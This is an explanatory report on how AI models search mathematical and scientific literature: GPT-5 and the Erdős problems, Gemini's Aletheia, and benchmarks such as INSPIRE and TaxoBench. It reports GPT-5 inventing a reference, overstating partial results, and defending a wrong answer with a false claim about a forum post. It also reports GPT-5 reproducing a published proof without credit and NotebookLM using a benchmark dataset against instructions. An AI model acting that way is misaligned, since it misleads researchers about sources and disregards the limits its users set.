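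Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, wrote more than 1,500 papers and posed thousands of problems in papers and letters. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* says the English mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website in 2023 because he found it hard to track which ones people had solved. By the end of October 2025, he had collected 1,105 problems and marked 685 of them "open".

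On his site, Erdős Problems, Bloom notes beside each open problem that the status reflects his current belief and that papers he doesn't know about may already solve it. According to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), "open" in practice meant roughly that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a solution without finding one. Mehtaab Sawhney, a coauthor, had spent time on problem 490 as a graduate student before he found a 1976 paper that solved it. The paper's title, "On a problem of P. Erdős", gives searchers little help because it doesn't identify the problem.

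### The search with GPT-5

Sawhney, by then at Columbia University, started with problem 339, which looked too easy to be unsolved, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* Erdős and Ronald Graham had posed it among many other problems in a 100-page paper that about 700 later papers cite. A citation search would have returned all 700 without showing which one dealt with problem 339. Sawhney gave GPT-5 Pro a screenshot of the problem's web page, and it found the solution on the first try.

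He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then searched for solutions to every problem marked open. Each time, they gave GPT-5 a link to the problem or a screenshot of it, and told it to look online for a full or partial solution even though the website listed the problem as open. They ran many of these searches in parallel, had GPT-5 filter the replies, and checked the references themselves. The problem numbers didn't help them find old papers, because Bloom had only recently assigned them.

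The search found published solutions to ten problems, though the one for problem 883 settled only the second of its two parts. It also found noteworthy partial results on ten others. Sawhney and Sellke saw no invented references, although GPT-5 sometimes overstated partial progress. They did not report how many replies they or the filter rejected, so the precision of the search is unknown.

Timothy Gowers, who contributed to the same report, did receive an invented reference when he asked GPT-5 Pro to support a step in a proof. After he complained, the model pointed him to a real and highly relevant paper but got the authors' names wrong.

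### What had hidden the answers

Problem 515 is a case of different vocabulary. It concerns entire functions, which are smooth functions defined for every complex number, such as the exponential function. The problem is whether, for every entire function f that is not a polynomial, there is a path to infinity along which the integral of 1/|f|^λ is finite for every positive λ. Lewis, Rossi and Weitsman proved in 1984 that there is, according to a copy of Bloom's entry, *Problem #515*, on primereboot.pages.dev.

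Their paper is about subharmonic functions, whose value at the centre of a circle is never more than their average around it. It doesn't mention Erdős or his problem, and in place of |f| it has e^u, where u is subharmonic. The logarithm of |f| is subharmonic, so a reader can set u = log |f|. Then e^(−λu) equals 1/|f|^λ, and the theorem answers the question.

The theorem applies only if the paper's definition of "subharmonic" allows a function to equal minus infinity, as log |f| does wherever f is zero. Sawhney and Sellke still had to check this, and GPT-5 helped them find the passages that made it clear. GPT-5 later found a 256-page survey that mentions, on page 27, the connection to problem 515.

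For problem 750, GPT-5 found a partial result that needed a short deduction. The problem is about graphs, which are sets of points with some pairs joined by lines. The question is whether, for every small ε, there is a graph that needs infinitely many colours if joined points must have different colours, but in which every set of m points contains at least (½ − ε)m points with no lines between them.

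A 1982 paper that Erdős co-authored proved a slightly different result. It constructed such a graph in which every set of m points contains at least (1 − ε)m points that divide into two groups, with no lines inside either group. The larger group must contain at least half of these points, which is enough to answer the question. For example, with m = 100 and ε = 0.1, the theorem gives at least 90 points, so the larger group has at least 45, and the question asked for only 40. GPT-5 supplied this step without being asked.

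The answer to problem 1043 was in a brief comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper by Pommerenke. For a polynomial whose leading coefficient is 1, consider the region of the complex plane where its absolute value is at most 1. The problem is whether there is always a line on which this region casts a shadow no longer than 2. Pommerenke showed that there isn't, by describing a region whose shadow is longer than 2.386 on every line. Even the paper's entry in MathSciNet, the standard database of mathematical reviews, doesn't mention the comment. The comment relied on his earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained.

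A citation search might well have led to Pommerenke's paper, since it solves several other problems from the same 1958 source. But the searcher would still have had to notice the remark and recognize that it answered the question.

### A "ratio cover" and an approximate Pareto set

In all three cases, the answer was in the problem's own field or a neighbouring one. Bubeck and colleagues also describe a search that reached a more distant field. For a problem in statistics, Nikita Zhivotovskiy, of the University of California, Berkeley, and four colleagues had proved a theorem about what they called ratio covers.

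Suppose a company scores every battery it could build on capacity and lifespan. A shortlist is a 2-ratio cover if, for every possible battery, some battery on the shortlist has at least half its capacity and at least half its lifespan. In general, a set A is an α-ratio cover of a set K if for every θ in K there is a φ in A such that

θⱼ ≤ α × φⱼ for every score j.

The theorem applies to convex sets, in which any weighted average of two possible lists of scores is also possible. It guarantees a 32-ratio cover with at most 2^(8d) members, where d is the number of scores.

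In August 2025, before the theorem was public, Zhivotovskiy gave GPT-5 the statement and asked for similar known results in other areas, suggesting geometry and statistics. After eight minutes, GPT-5 answered that a ratio cover was essentially an "approximate Pareto set" from multi-objective optimisation, the study of choices that involve several goals at once. It cited a paper by Papadimitriou and Yannakakis from 2000.

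A battery is Pareto-optimal if no other is better on one score without being worse on another. There can be very many such batteries, so researchers use a smaller, approximate set. For every possible battery, this set contains one that is within a factor of 1 + ε of it on every score. With α = 1 + ε, this is the same condition as a ratio cover.

The connection was not obvious from the older paper, and Zhivotovskiy says a reader could have mistaken it for a hallucination. He had to work through the proof to confirm it. The proof divides the possible scores into boxes in which the highest value of each score is 1 + ε times the lowest, and keeps one option from each nonempty box. If two scores each range from 1 to 1,024 and 1 + ε is 2, each score needs ten intervals, so there are 100 boxes. If the scores range up to about a million, there are 400 boxes.

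The limit in Zhivotovskiy's theorem does not grow with the range of the scores, though the theorem requires the set to be convex. The connection found in the search led his team to extend the theorem to covers with a factor of 1 + ε. This extension improved on the classical limit for convex problems.

### How this differs from matching words

A lexical search for "ratio cover" would have matched little in a paper on Pareto sets. GPT-5 probably restated the claim without the original field's vocabulary, recalled or guessed what another field might call the same thing, and checked whether the theorem it found implied the claim. Dense retrieval can also connect different vocabularies, but it would not have shown Sawhney and Sellke that the larger of the two groups answers problem 750.

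The published record shows that GPT-5 received a bare mathematical statement and returned a paper written in other terms, often with an argument connecting the two. Any account of the steps in between is an inference. The report does not establish whether GPT-5 remembered the paper on Pareto sets from its training or found it on the web, or which search terms it tried. For problem 515, it may have learned the connection from the survey instead of working it out.

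The report also doesn't compare GPT-5 with other search methods, such as BM25 or a dense retriever, on the same problems, so the size of its advantage over ordinary searching is unknown. Several of the report's authors worked for OpenAI. This matters little for the solutions, which any mathematician can check, but more for the claims about how GPT-5 found them.

Mathematics also suits this kind of search unusually well. An Erdős problem is a short, fairly exact statement that a single paper can settle. Swanson, by contrast, had to join claims from two separate literatures to connect fish oil with Raynaud's syndrome, and his conclusion still needed a clinical trial.

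### A proof without its source

GPT-5 can also reproduce a published argument without naming the paper. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked it a question they had been curious about for years, on what the report calls clique-avoiding codes.

In a group of n people, some pairs are friends. A parity check covers certain pairs, and a pattern of friendships passes the check if an even number of those pairs are friends. A clique is a pattern in which two or more people are all friends with one another and there are no other friendships. The problem is to find the fewest checks needed for every clique to fail at least one. For three people, one check covering all three pairs is enough, because every clique has an odd number of friendships: a clique of two has one, and a clique of three has three.

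GPT-5 at first kept giving the answer as about n. It supported this with several faulty arguments and a false claim that one of the researchers had asked the question on an online forum and received that answer. When the researchers challenged it, it produced an elegant and correct proof that at least n/2 checks, rounded down, are necessary. The researchers then found a construction showing that n/2 are also enough.

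They soon learned that Noga Alon, a mathematician at Princeton, had posted the same result almost three years earlier. GPT-5's proof was identical to his. When someone asked GPT-5 Pro about the question in a new session, it gave the answer and cited the theorem in Alon's paper, "Graph-Codes".

Bubeck and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 had apparently reproduced Alon's proof without identifying its source. The match makes this likely, though two people can also find the same short proof independently. GPT-5 was first asked for a solution and later asked what was already known, so researchers who get a proof from a model should ask separately, in a new session, whether anyone has published it.

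### The announcement of October 2025

eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Sellke announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten Erdős problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then wrote that the model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found papers that he personally had not known about. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called it embarrassing (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*). Weil deleted his post and said he had misunderstood Sellke's post (Sherwood News, *OpenAI claimed a math breakthrough this weekend only to be smacked down*). Bloom still called the search itself "already useful and impressive enough".

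### The Gemini study of 700 problems

Two months later, a team led by Google DeepMind tried all 700 problems that Bloom then marked as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's agent, Aletheia, which was built on the company's Gemini model and could either solve a problem or find an existing solution. Aletheia checked its own answers and passed 212 of them on to human mathematicians.

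| The mathematicians' verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 |
| Correct, but for a misread or badly stated problem | 50 |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 |
| Too ambiguous to judge | 12 |

Eight of the 13 useful answers were already in the literature. Aletheia cited the published solution for five of these. It worked out the other three itself, and people then found earlier solutions. The remaining five answers seemed to be new, but three of them solved only part of a problem, and the team's experts thought none would merit a research paper on its own.

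Two mathematicians had settled problem 1089 with an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without knowing that Erdős had posed it. Feng and colleagues also mention problem 707. Other researchers found that Marshall Hall had settled it with an example in 1947, decades before Erdős posed it, so no search for papers citing the problem could have found Hall's paper.

The team was surprised that the longest and hardest step was finding out whether a solution was already in the literature and whether it addressed the intended problem. At one point they had counted nine new solutions instead of five. They also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without credit. They read Aletheia's reasoning logs for the three rediscovered solutions and saw no copying from the published ones, but the logs cannot rule out that Aletheia learned those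 solutions during training. Checking a proof by computer doesn't reveal copying either, because it only tests whether the proof is correct.

### What a failed search is worth

Nobody can calculate the recall of the GPT-5 search, because the number of published solutions still unfound is unknown, but the Gemini study provides an upper limit. Aletheia identified solutions published between 1977 and 2010 to problems 333, 591, 705 and 992. Judging by their numbers, all four problems were already on Bloom's list when Sawhney and Sellke searched it, so GPT-5 found at most 10 of 14 solutions, or 71 percent.

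The true figure was probably much lower. Scientific American reported that AI tools helped move about 100 problems to "solved" between October 2025 and February 2026, mostly by searching the literature, although some of those problems may have been added to the list after the first search.

After the GPT-5 results, Bloom, the mathematician Terence Tao and others began to post failed searches on the website too. Bubeck and colleagues call these a "soft certificate" that a solution is unlikely to have been published. The strength of this evidence depends on the recall of the search. Suppose that one in five problems marked open has a published solution. If a search would find 70 percent of these solutions, a failed search lowers the chance that one exists from 20 to 7 percent. If it would find only 30 percent, the chance is still 15 percent. A second failed search with a similar model adds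 less evidence than an independent search would, because both models are likely to miss the same papers.

Some claims that a problem's answer isn't already available have proved wrong. First Proof, a test of AI on unpublished results, tried its questions on language models beforehand to make sure that the answers weren't in the training data. A partial proof for one question then turned up in an archived copy of the personal website of Martin Hairer, who had written the question. An audit of *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, removed a problem in group theory because its answer was already in the literature.

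Claims that a proof is new also rely on failed searches. On Christmas Day 2025, two enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, announced that a language model had solved problem 333. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had co-written a 1977 paper that settled it. In January 2026, Barreto and Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that a forum member with a record of finding earlier proofs looked for one and found none, but it acknowledges that nobody can rule out an earlier proof. Tao noted that similar results had been proved by similar methods, and that most earlier AI solutions had later been found in the literature.

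Models have since proved much harder results. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart (OpenAI, *Model disproves discrete geometry conjecture*). Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* lists this among three famous problems on the site that AI has solved. Such proofs also need a check for earlier work. The model's main tool was number fields, and *Unit distance remarks*, a commentary by mathematicians on the conjecture, notes that the idea of using them to seek counterexamples was "not altogether new".

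For less prominent problems, the whole proof may already exist. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives counts from a wiki that Tao started to track AI work on the Erdős problems. AI systems had produced results on 81 problems (assuming the wiki's categories do not overlap) with little human help, at a time when no earlier solution was known. People later found comparable work in the literature for 24 of them.

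## INSPIRE and TaxoBench: how much prior work research agents find

Most research problems are less exact than an Erdős problem. The papers that will help usually depend on the solution, which nobody has found yet. For example, an engineer who wants to keep ice off propellers might heat the blades, coat them or change their shape, and each solution would draw on different literature.

In *INSPIRE*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents search at this early stage. They gave agents problems already solved in computer science papers, withheld the solutions, and checked how many of the earlier papers behind each solution the agents found.

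### From a finished paper back to its problem

The researchers built and ran each test case as follows:

1. They chose a recent, influential paper as the target. The test has 476 targets, from 2025 and 2026.
2. They set a cut-off date three months before the target first appeared online, which excludes the target itself and work that appeared alongside it.
3. They collected the papers that the target cites and that appeared before the cut-off. Three language models graded how much the target depended on each one. A paper whose ideas form the basis of the target's method is worth 7 points, one that supplies a component is worth 3, and useful background is worth 1. Papers that supply tools or data are worth somewhat less, and incidental citations are worth nothing.
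4. Another model described the problem in about 180 words, leaving out the target's name, method and results.
5. An agent received this brief and a search tool that returned only papers from before the cut-off. It submitted up to ten papers, with the most useful first.

Each target has an average of 7.5 labelled papers. The graders had instructions to favour specialised papers over famous ones that any search would find, which makes the test harder.

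A separate model tried to identify each target from its brief, and the main results exclude targets it guessed with reasonable confidence. This removes briefs that give away the target, but not those that hint at its method. In one example from the benchmark's development, the model could not name the target but worked out what type of neural network the paper probably used.

### Words that the problem does not contain

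One project in the study by Kim and colleagues illustrates why a useful paper may share no vocabulary with the problem. Its researchers wanted to understand classifier-free guidance, a technique that makes AI-generated images match their prompts more closely. They analysed a simplified version and found that its effect depended on the difference between two covariance matrices, which record how strongly pairs of variables vary together. They then searched for work on such differences and found a 2018 paper on contrastive principal component analysis, a way of finding patterns that are stronger in one dataset than in another. Their original question did not mention covariance, so they knew what to search for only after solving part of the problem.

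Almost half of the papers that researchers in the study credited (49.5 percent) came from outside their project's subject area.

A model can try to guess the missing vocabulary. Kim and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to write abstracts of imaginary papers that might help, including at least one from a neighbouring field in that field's own terms, and then searched for real papers that resembled those abstracts. For the projects' central questions, this lowered recall@20 from 0.40 to 0.23 or less, depending on how they combined the searches.

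Newer models are much better at choosing search terms. When an agent could search only for exact patterns of text, its recall@20 on the central questions was 0.06 with GPT-4.1 and 0.52 with Claude Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 had to come up with matching words itself, though it may have remembered some of them, since all but six of the 207 finished papers appeared before its training data ended.

### Results on 476 problems

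| Model | Share of labelled papers found | Found at least one | Found at least three | Searches returned none | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21.5% | 72.3% | 32.1% | 17.4% | 0.284 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.5% | 60.3% | 17.5% | 31.1% | 0.189 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 12.2% | 55.9% | 13.4% | 30.5% | 0.164 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.0% | 52.1% | 10.4% | 35.3% | 0.151 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.2% | 40.3% | 4.7% | 52.5% | 0.110 |
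| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 7.1% | 35.7% | 4.2% | 56.1% | 0.082 |

Claude Opus 5 submitted at least one labelled paper for 72.3 percent of targets. Among targets with enough labelled papers, it submitted at least three for 32.1 percent and at least five for only 6.7 percent.

Agents did not make up for poorer searches by making more of them. Gemini 3.5 Flash used its tools 34.7 times per target and Opus 5 used them 21.1 times, but Opus 5 scored nearly twice as high. Ding and colleagues did not test the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

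### Exposure, selection and ranking

Ding and colleagues sorted each agent's losses into three types, much as PatEx-Gym does for patents: labelled papers that its searches never returned (exposure), those they returned but the agent did not submit (selection), and those it ranked too low in its submission (ranking).

Suppose the target is a paper on ice-resistant propellers with three labelled papers: the turbine report on rime accretion (7 points), a paper on propeller coatings (3 points) and a review of drones in bad weather (1 point). INSPIRE's version of nDCG multiplies each paper's points by the usual weight for its rank (1, 0.63 and 0.5 for the first three). Listing the three papers in this order gives 7 × 1 + 3 × 0.63 + 1 × 0.5 = 9.39, the highest possible total.

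The agent's searches return the coatings paper and the review but not the turbine report. In the best order, these two would score 3 + 0.63 = 3.63 out of a maximum of 9.39, or 0.39, so the agent loses 0.61 through exposure. It then leaves out the review. The coatings paper alone could score at most 3/9.39, or 0.32, so the agent loses another 0.07 through selection. Finally, it puts an unlabelled paper first and the coatings paper second, which scores 1.89/9.39, or 0.20, so it loses 0.12 through ranking.

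The table shows the average losses in the real test. Each row adds up to 1.

| Model | Lost through exposure | Lost through selection | Lost through ranking | Final nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.520 | 0.094 | 0.102 | 0.284 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.677 | 0.054 | 0.080 | 0.189 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.674 | 0.093 | 0.069 | 0.164 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.710 | 0.072 | 0.067 | 0.151 |
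| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.816 | 0.036 | 0.038 | 0.110 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.847 | 0.034 | 0.037 | 0.082 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B after training | 0.749 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.166 |

Exposure accounts for most of the loss for every model. An agent that has seen few useful papers has few to leave out, so a small loss through selection doesn't necessarily show good judgement. Comparing Sonnet 5 with GPT-5.6-Sol is fairer because their searches returned papers of almost equal value. GPT-5.6-Sol lost considerably more of that value than Sonnet 5 when choosing what to submit.

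The figures don't show why the searches missed a paper. The agent may never have thought of the right idea, it may have worded the query badly, or the search tool may have ranked the paper too low. Later searches did help, since halfway through, the agents had seen only about 64 to 74 percent of the value they would eventually see.

### Papers shown but not opened

Agents that search better can end up losing relevant papers at a later stage instead. In *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail*, Li and Zhao (2026) studied 540 questions from AutoResearchBench, each of which describes one paper by several conditions and asks an agent to identify it. They told an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna either to search with the whole question word for word or to write short keyword queries.

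| | Whole question | Keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 96 | 133 |
| Wrong, paper never shown or opened | 333 | 64 |
| Wrong, paper shown but not opened | 67 | 277 |
| Wrong, paper opened | 44 | 66 |

Keyword queries nearly eliminated the failures in which the agent never saw the paper, but accuracy rose only from 17.8 to 24.6 percent. Even when the right paper first appeared among the top five results, the agent did not open it in 83 of 175 cases. Limits on turns or text were part of the problem, ending the run in 167 of the 277 failures where the agent saw the paper but did not open it.

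Li and Zhao then made the agent look inside at least one unread paper after each search before it could search again or answer. It made 27 percent more attempts to read papers, but it opened the right one on only eight more questions (199, up from 191). Accuracy did not change, because 60 answers became right and 60 became wrong.

The researchers had also included papers that answered the wider benchmark's questions in the full-text part of the collection. These made up about half of its 7,703 papers, so the right paper probably came up more often than in an ordinary search. INSPIRE's agents had to find several papers without being told what would make a paper relevant, which may be why exposure remained their main difficulty.

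### Training on search records made with hindsight

Ding and colleagues also used their method to train Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the weakest model in the test. For targets from 2023 and 2024, they had a teacher model, GPT-5.5, produce search records for Qwen to imitate. They gave the teacher the brief and, privately, the titles and shortened abstracts of up to 12 of the most important papers the target cited.

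A teacher that knows the answers could simply list them, which would be useless to a student that has to search. The researchers prevented this in several ways:

- The private list left out the papers' identification numbers, and the teacher could submit a paper only after an ordinary search had returned it.
- They replayed each record with the same search tool and cut-off date that the student would have.
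- They rejected records that copied text from the private list, searched for a particular paper by name, or included papers from after the cut-off.
- They kept at most one record per target, the best of four attempts, and only if it scored above a set threshold.
- They removed the private list and the teacher's reasoning before training, which left the brief, the searches and their results.

Training raised the model's nDCG@10 on the 476 later targets from 0.082 to 0.166, slightly above GPT-5.6-Sol's score. Its searches returned nothing useful for 29.4 percent of targets, down from 56.1 percent before training. In absolute terms, nearly all of the improvement came from exposure, meaning what the searches returned, though the trained model also kept a larger share of the value it found.

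These precautions keep the answer out of the record, but knowing the answer still influences the teacher's queries. A teacher that has read about rime accretion might search for "ice growth on rotating blades", and the student couldn't tell why from the brief. The student may have learned to make good guesses, or it may just have learned to try more varied queries. The researchers could find out which by training a second student on records that the same teacher produced without the private list.

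The student may also have learned which papers tend to be useful. INSPIRE's labels include papers up to four years older than the target, so some papers could be labels for both training and test targets. Because the researchers chose records by score, the choice of score also influenced what the student learned.

### TaxoBench: finding the papers for a survey

Someone writing a survey of a field needs to find many papers on a known topic. *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents do this, using 72 highly cited surveys about language models and the papers that each survey's authors had classified, an average of 53 per survey. Agents received the topic, searched the web, and produced their own classified list.

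The researchers tested seven commercial research agents in late 2025. OpenAI's Deep Research, running on o3, did best, finding 20.9 percent of the experts' papers. Gemini found 15.2 percent and Grok 12.8 percent, while the other four found less than 7 percent. Results vary between runs, and o3 averaged 17.8 percent over three repeated runs.

Zhang and colleagues later repeated the test with three newer models.

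| Agent | Recall | Precision | Papers listed per survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, first test | 20.9% | 29.3% | 35 |
| Kimi-K3 | 20.9% | 18.7% | 66 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 23.8% | 13.7% | 94 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 25.1% | 8.0% | 171 |

The newer agents gained little recall for the number of papers they listed. Qwen3.8-Max listed almost five times as many papers as o3, but its recall was only about four percentage points higher. The retest may understate progress because the researchers made it harder by replacing the survey's title with a neutral description, so that agents could not look up the survey and copy its references.

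In the first test, agents listed the source survey itself 119 times, so they may have copied papers from its bibliography. Listing the survey did not raise their recall, because it was not one of the papers they had to find. Qwen accounted for 77 of the 119 cases but found only 4.4 percent of the experts' papers, so if it did copy, it missed most of them. In another test, described in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Google's NotebookLM used the benchmark's public dataset despite an instruction not to, and the researchers did not score its search.

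The ranking of the original seven agents is not very reliable, because they received different instructions. DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao could list only papers available on arXiv, a preprint site. Gemini's instructions described the field of every survey as "LLM alignment" because of a template error.

Unfamiliar vocabulary probably explains fewer of the missed papers in TaxoBench than in INSPIRE, since the papers in a survey usually share its subject. An agent may find hundreds of papers that fit a topic and still have to guess which 53 the experts chose.

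Agents rarely fail completely when the query states what to look for. *ScholarQuest* (2026) gave three paper-search agents 1,111 such queries, and at least one agent found a correct paper for all but 20 of them. On those 20, the agents looked at an average of 408 to 895 papers each, so they were searching in the wrong places.

### Useful papers without a label

INSPIRE and TaxoBench both take their labels from citations, which leave out useful papers. This especially affects INSPIRE, because a problem can have several solutions. If the target paper prevented icing with a coating, an agent that finds the best research on heated blades gets no credit for it. Ding and colleagues acknowledge this and say the score measures how much of one paper's route to a solution an agent recovers.

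Even coauthors of the same paper can disagree about which earlier work was useful. In a small comparison by Kim and colleagues, one paper's coauthors picked out 43 to 60 percent of the earlier papers that its first author had credited. A perfect score is therefore unrealistic, but one paper is too few to show what score would be realistic.

INSPIRE also leaves out many of the papers that a target did cite. It counts at most ten per target, all of them on arXiv and no more than four years older than the target. The 2018 paper that helped explain classifier-free guidance would be too old to count for a 2025 target. The test may therefore miss some of the most interesting connections between fields.

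Following citations would not fill all the gaps. In the study by Kim and colleagues, about two thirds of the uncited papers that researchers found useful for subfield questions shared no references with the finished paper.

INSPIRE's grades are also uncertain. Kim and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of INSPIRE's three graders, each finished paper with its bibliography and asked which earlier papers had inspired it. For the central research questions, it picked only 32 percent of the papers that the researchers themselves credited. Grading each reference separately, as INSPIRE's models do, may be easier, but nobody has checked the models' grades with the researchers who wrote the target papers.

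### Remembering the target

As in the time-sliced tests of biomedical hypotheses, a cut-off date does not stop a model from using its training data. The model might recognise the target paper's problem and search for papers it learned about from that paper's bibliography. Ding and colleagues did not control for this.

Kim and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing 23 papers from 2025 with 23 from May to August 2026. GPT-5.6-Sol's training data ended in February 2026, so it could have seen only the first group. On the central questions, its recall@20 was 0.07 higher than a dense retriever's for the earlier papers and 0.06 higher for the later ones. This is some evidence against a large effect of memory, but a comparison of so few papers could miss a moderate one.

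Knowing the solution helps even when a model cannot have memorised the bibliography. Kim and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-Sol the titles and abstracts of the later papers, without a search tool, and asked it to name useful earlier work. Its first 20 suggestions included 48 percent of the papers that the researchers had credited. Given only the research question and a search tool, it found 47 percent. An INSPIRE brief that hints at the solution could therefore raise an agent's score substantially. A model's memory of the target could do the same, while the missing labels lower the score. Opus 5's 21.5 percent could therefore overstate or understate how much useful work it finds.

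## Training and testing agents for cross-domain recall

Developers can't tell from an overall recall figure, such as Claude Opus 5's 21.5 percent on INSPIRE, whether an agent misses papers in other fields more often than papers in the question's own field. They need to know this before they can train an agent to search across fields. Researchers have tested many of the parts of such training, though mostly one at a time. Several of the best-suited tests and rewards are still proposals.

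### Recall by distance

The simplest test is to report recall separately for relevant documents whose labels are close to the question's and for those whose labels are distant. Ayaou and colleagues did this for single patent queries and found a large gap between the two groups. Applying the test to search agents is a proposal, but it requires only the agents' search records and the documents' labels.

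Suppose 74 percent of the relevant documents are in the question's class and 26 percent are outside it. A developer compares an agent with two modified versions of it.

| Version | Recall, same class | Recall, other classes | Total recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 10% | 39.6% |
| Better within the class | 60% | 10% | 47.0% |
| Better outside the class | 50% | 20% | 42.2% |

The version with the highest total is no better than the original at finding documents in other classes. The version that finds twice as many of those documents gains only 2.6 points overall, so a developer who looks only at totals would discard it.

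Two groups are a crude measure, so testers could use a classification's hierarchy to define more levels of distance. For a popcorn top in class B65D, another document in B65D would be at distance 0, one elsewhere in B65 at distance 1, one elsewhere in section B at distance 2, and one in another section, such as an oil can in F16N, at distance 3. If a document has several codes, the nearest one would count. Testers should also report the number of relevant documents at each distance, because small counts make recall volatile. If a test has only 20 relevant documents at distance 3, finding one more raises recall there by five percentage points.

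Labels do not always reflect how hard a document is to find, because a patent in a distant class may use the same words as the question and one in the same class may use none of them. Testers could also group documents by how many of the question's words they contain. An agent that does badly only when the words differ needs better queries. One that also misses documents in distant classes that use the question's words may be restricting its searches to one class.

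### Estimating how many documents remain

Measuring recall at any distance requires a list of the relevant documents. When nobody has such a list, capture-recapture can estimate how many documents it would contain. Ecologists use this method to estimate fish populations by marking the fish in one catch, releasing them, and checking what share of a later catch is marked.

Suppose one search finds 60 relevant documents, another finds 50, and 30 are in both. The second search found half of the first search's documents. If it also found half of all relevant documents, there must be 100 of them:

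total = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100

Together the searches found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 documents, so their combined recall appears to be 80 percent.

This assumes that the second search was as likely to find a document the first had missed as one the first had found. Differences in vocabulary can easily make that false. Suppose 40 more relevant documents use words that neither search tried. The overlap stays the same, so the estimate is still 100, but the true total is 140 and true recall is 80/140, or 57 percent. Two agents running on the same model are especially likely to omit the same search terms.

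The estimate can also err in the other direction. If one search covers only the question's class and the other excludes that class, they have no documents in common and the formula divides by zero.

Applying capture-recapture to search agents is also a proposal, and a developer who tries it should combine searches that are likely to fail for different reasons. A third search that follows citations instead of words could check the 80 percent estimate. If it finds 20 relevant documents, about 16 should already be among the 80 if the estimate is right. If only 11 are, recall is probably closer to 57 percent. Even this check may overestimate recall, because a citation search tends to reach documents linked to those already known. A random sample of unretrieved documents, as in the STAIRS test, is safer but takes much more reading.

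### Changing the labels

Testers could measure how much an agent depends on labels by running it on three copies of a collection: one with correct labels, one with no labels, and one with some plausible but wrong labels. The third copy might file the report on rime accretion under "corrosion", for example. If the agent's recall were much lower on the second and third copies than on the first, that would show that it relies on labels instead of checking the text.

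Testers would have to change the labels of relevant and irrelevant documents at the same rate, or a missing label would be a clue to whether a document is relevant. They could base the rate on the errors in a real catalogue such as MEDLINE.

This kind of test is a proposal, but researchers have already tested what happens when the words change.

### Rewording documents and questions

*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) introduces LIMIT, a collection in which short documents list what invented people like and queries ask who likes a given thing. BM25 did far better than the dense models on the original collection. In a version that replaced each item in the documents with a synonym, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89 percent, while that of Qwen3 Embedding, a dense model, fell by 38.9 percent.

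*PaperSearchQA* (2026) reworded the questions instead. It provides about 60,000 biomedical questions, each with a short answer in one of 16 million abstracts. A language model wrote the questions from the abstracts and tended to reuse their wording, so the researchers had a model rephrase a random half of the questions. A trained search agent answered 57.2 percent of the original questions correctly and 44.9 percent of the rephrased ones.

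Both tests mainly replace words with ordinary equivalents. A proposed harder test would rewrite documents in the terms of another field, as if a wind-power engineer had written the paper on propellers. An expert would have to confirm that each rewritten document still answers the question. The test would also need a control in which a model rewords each document using the terms of its own field, so that testers could separate the effect of unfamiliar vocabulary from the effect of the model's writing style.

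### Controlling for memory

An agent may also succeed because its model has already memorized the answer. In *PaperSearchQA*, a seven-billion-parameter model answered 29.7 percent of the questions correctly without searching, and 51.0 percent after training with a search tool. More than half of the final score could therefore have come from memory, so reporting that score alone would overstate how well the agent searches.

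LIMIT largely prevents models from answering from memory because its people and their preferences are invented. Tests on real collections need other controls, such as a run without a search tool or documents from after the model's training cut-off. For cross-domain recall, testers should apply these controls separately at each distance between fields. A model may remember a field's well-known papers but not an obscure connection to another field, or it may have memorised famous cross-field cases, such as the link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome.

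### The retriever: BRIGHT

Wang and colleagues selected search records for PatEx-Gym, and Ding and colleagues made theirs with hindsight for INSPIRE. Both sets of records train an agent's whole way of searching at once, so if the agent improves, it can be hard to tell why. Treating the retriever, query writing and the decision to stop separately makes it easier to find the weak part.

*BRIGHT* tests retrieval when connecting a question to a relevant document takes some reasoning. Su, Yen and colleagues collected 1,385 real questions for it on subjects such as biology, economics, coding and mathematics. For many of these questions, the relevant documents are web pages that people linked to in their answers on a question-and-answer site. For some mathematics problems, they are theorems that help solve the problem.

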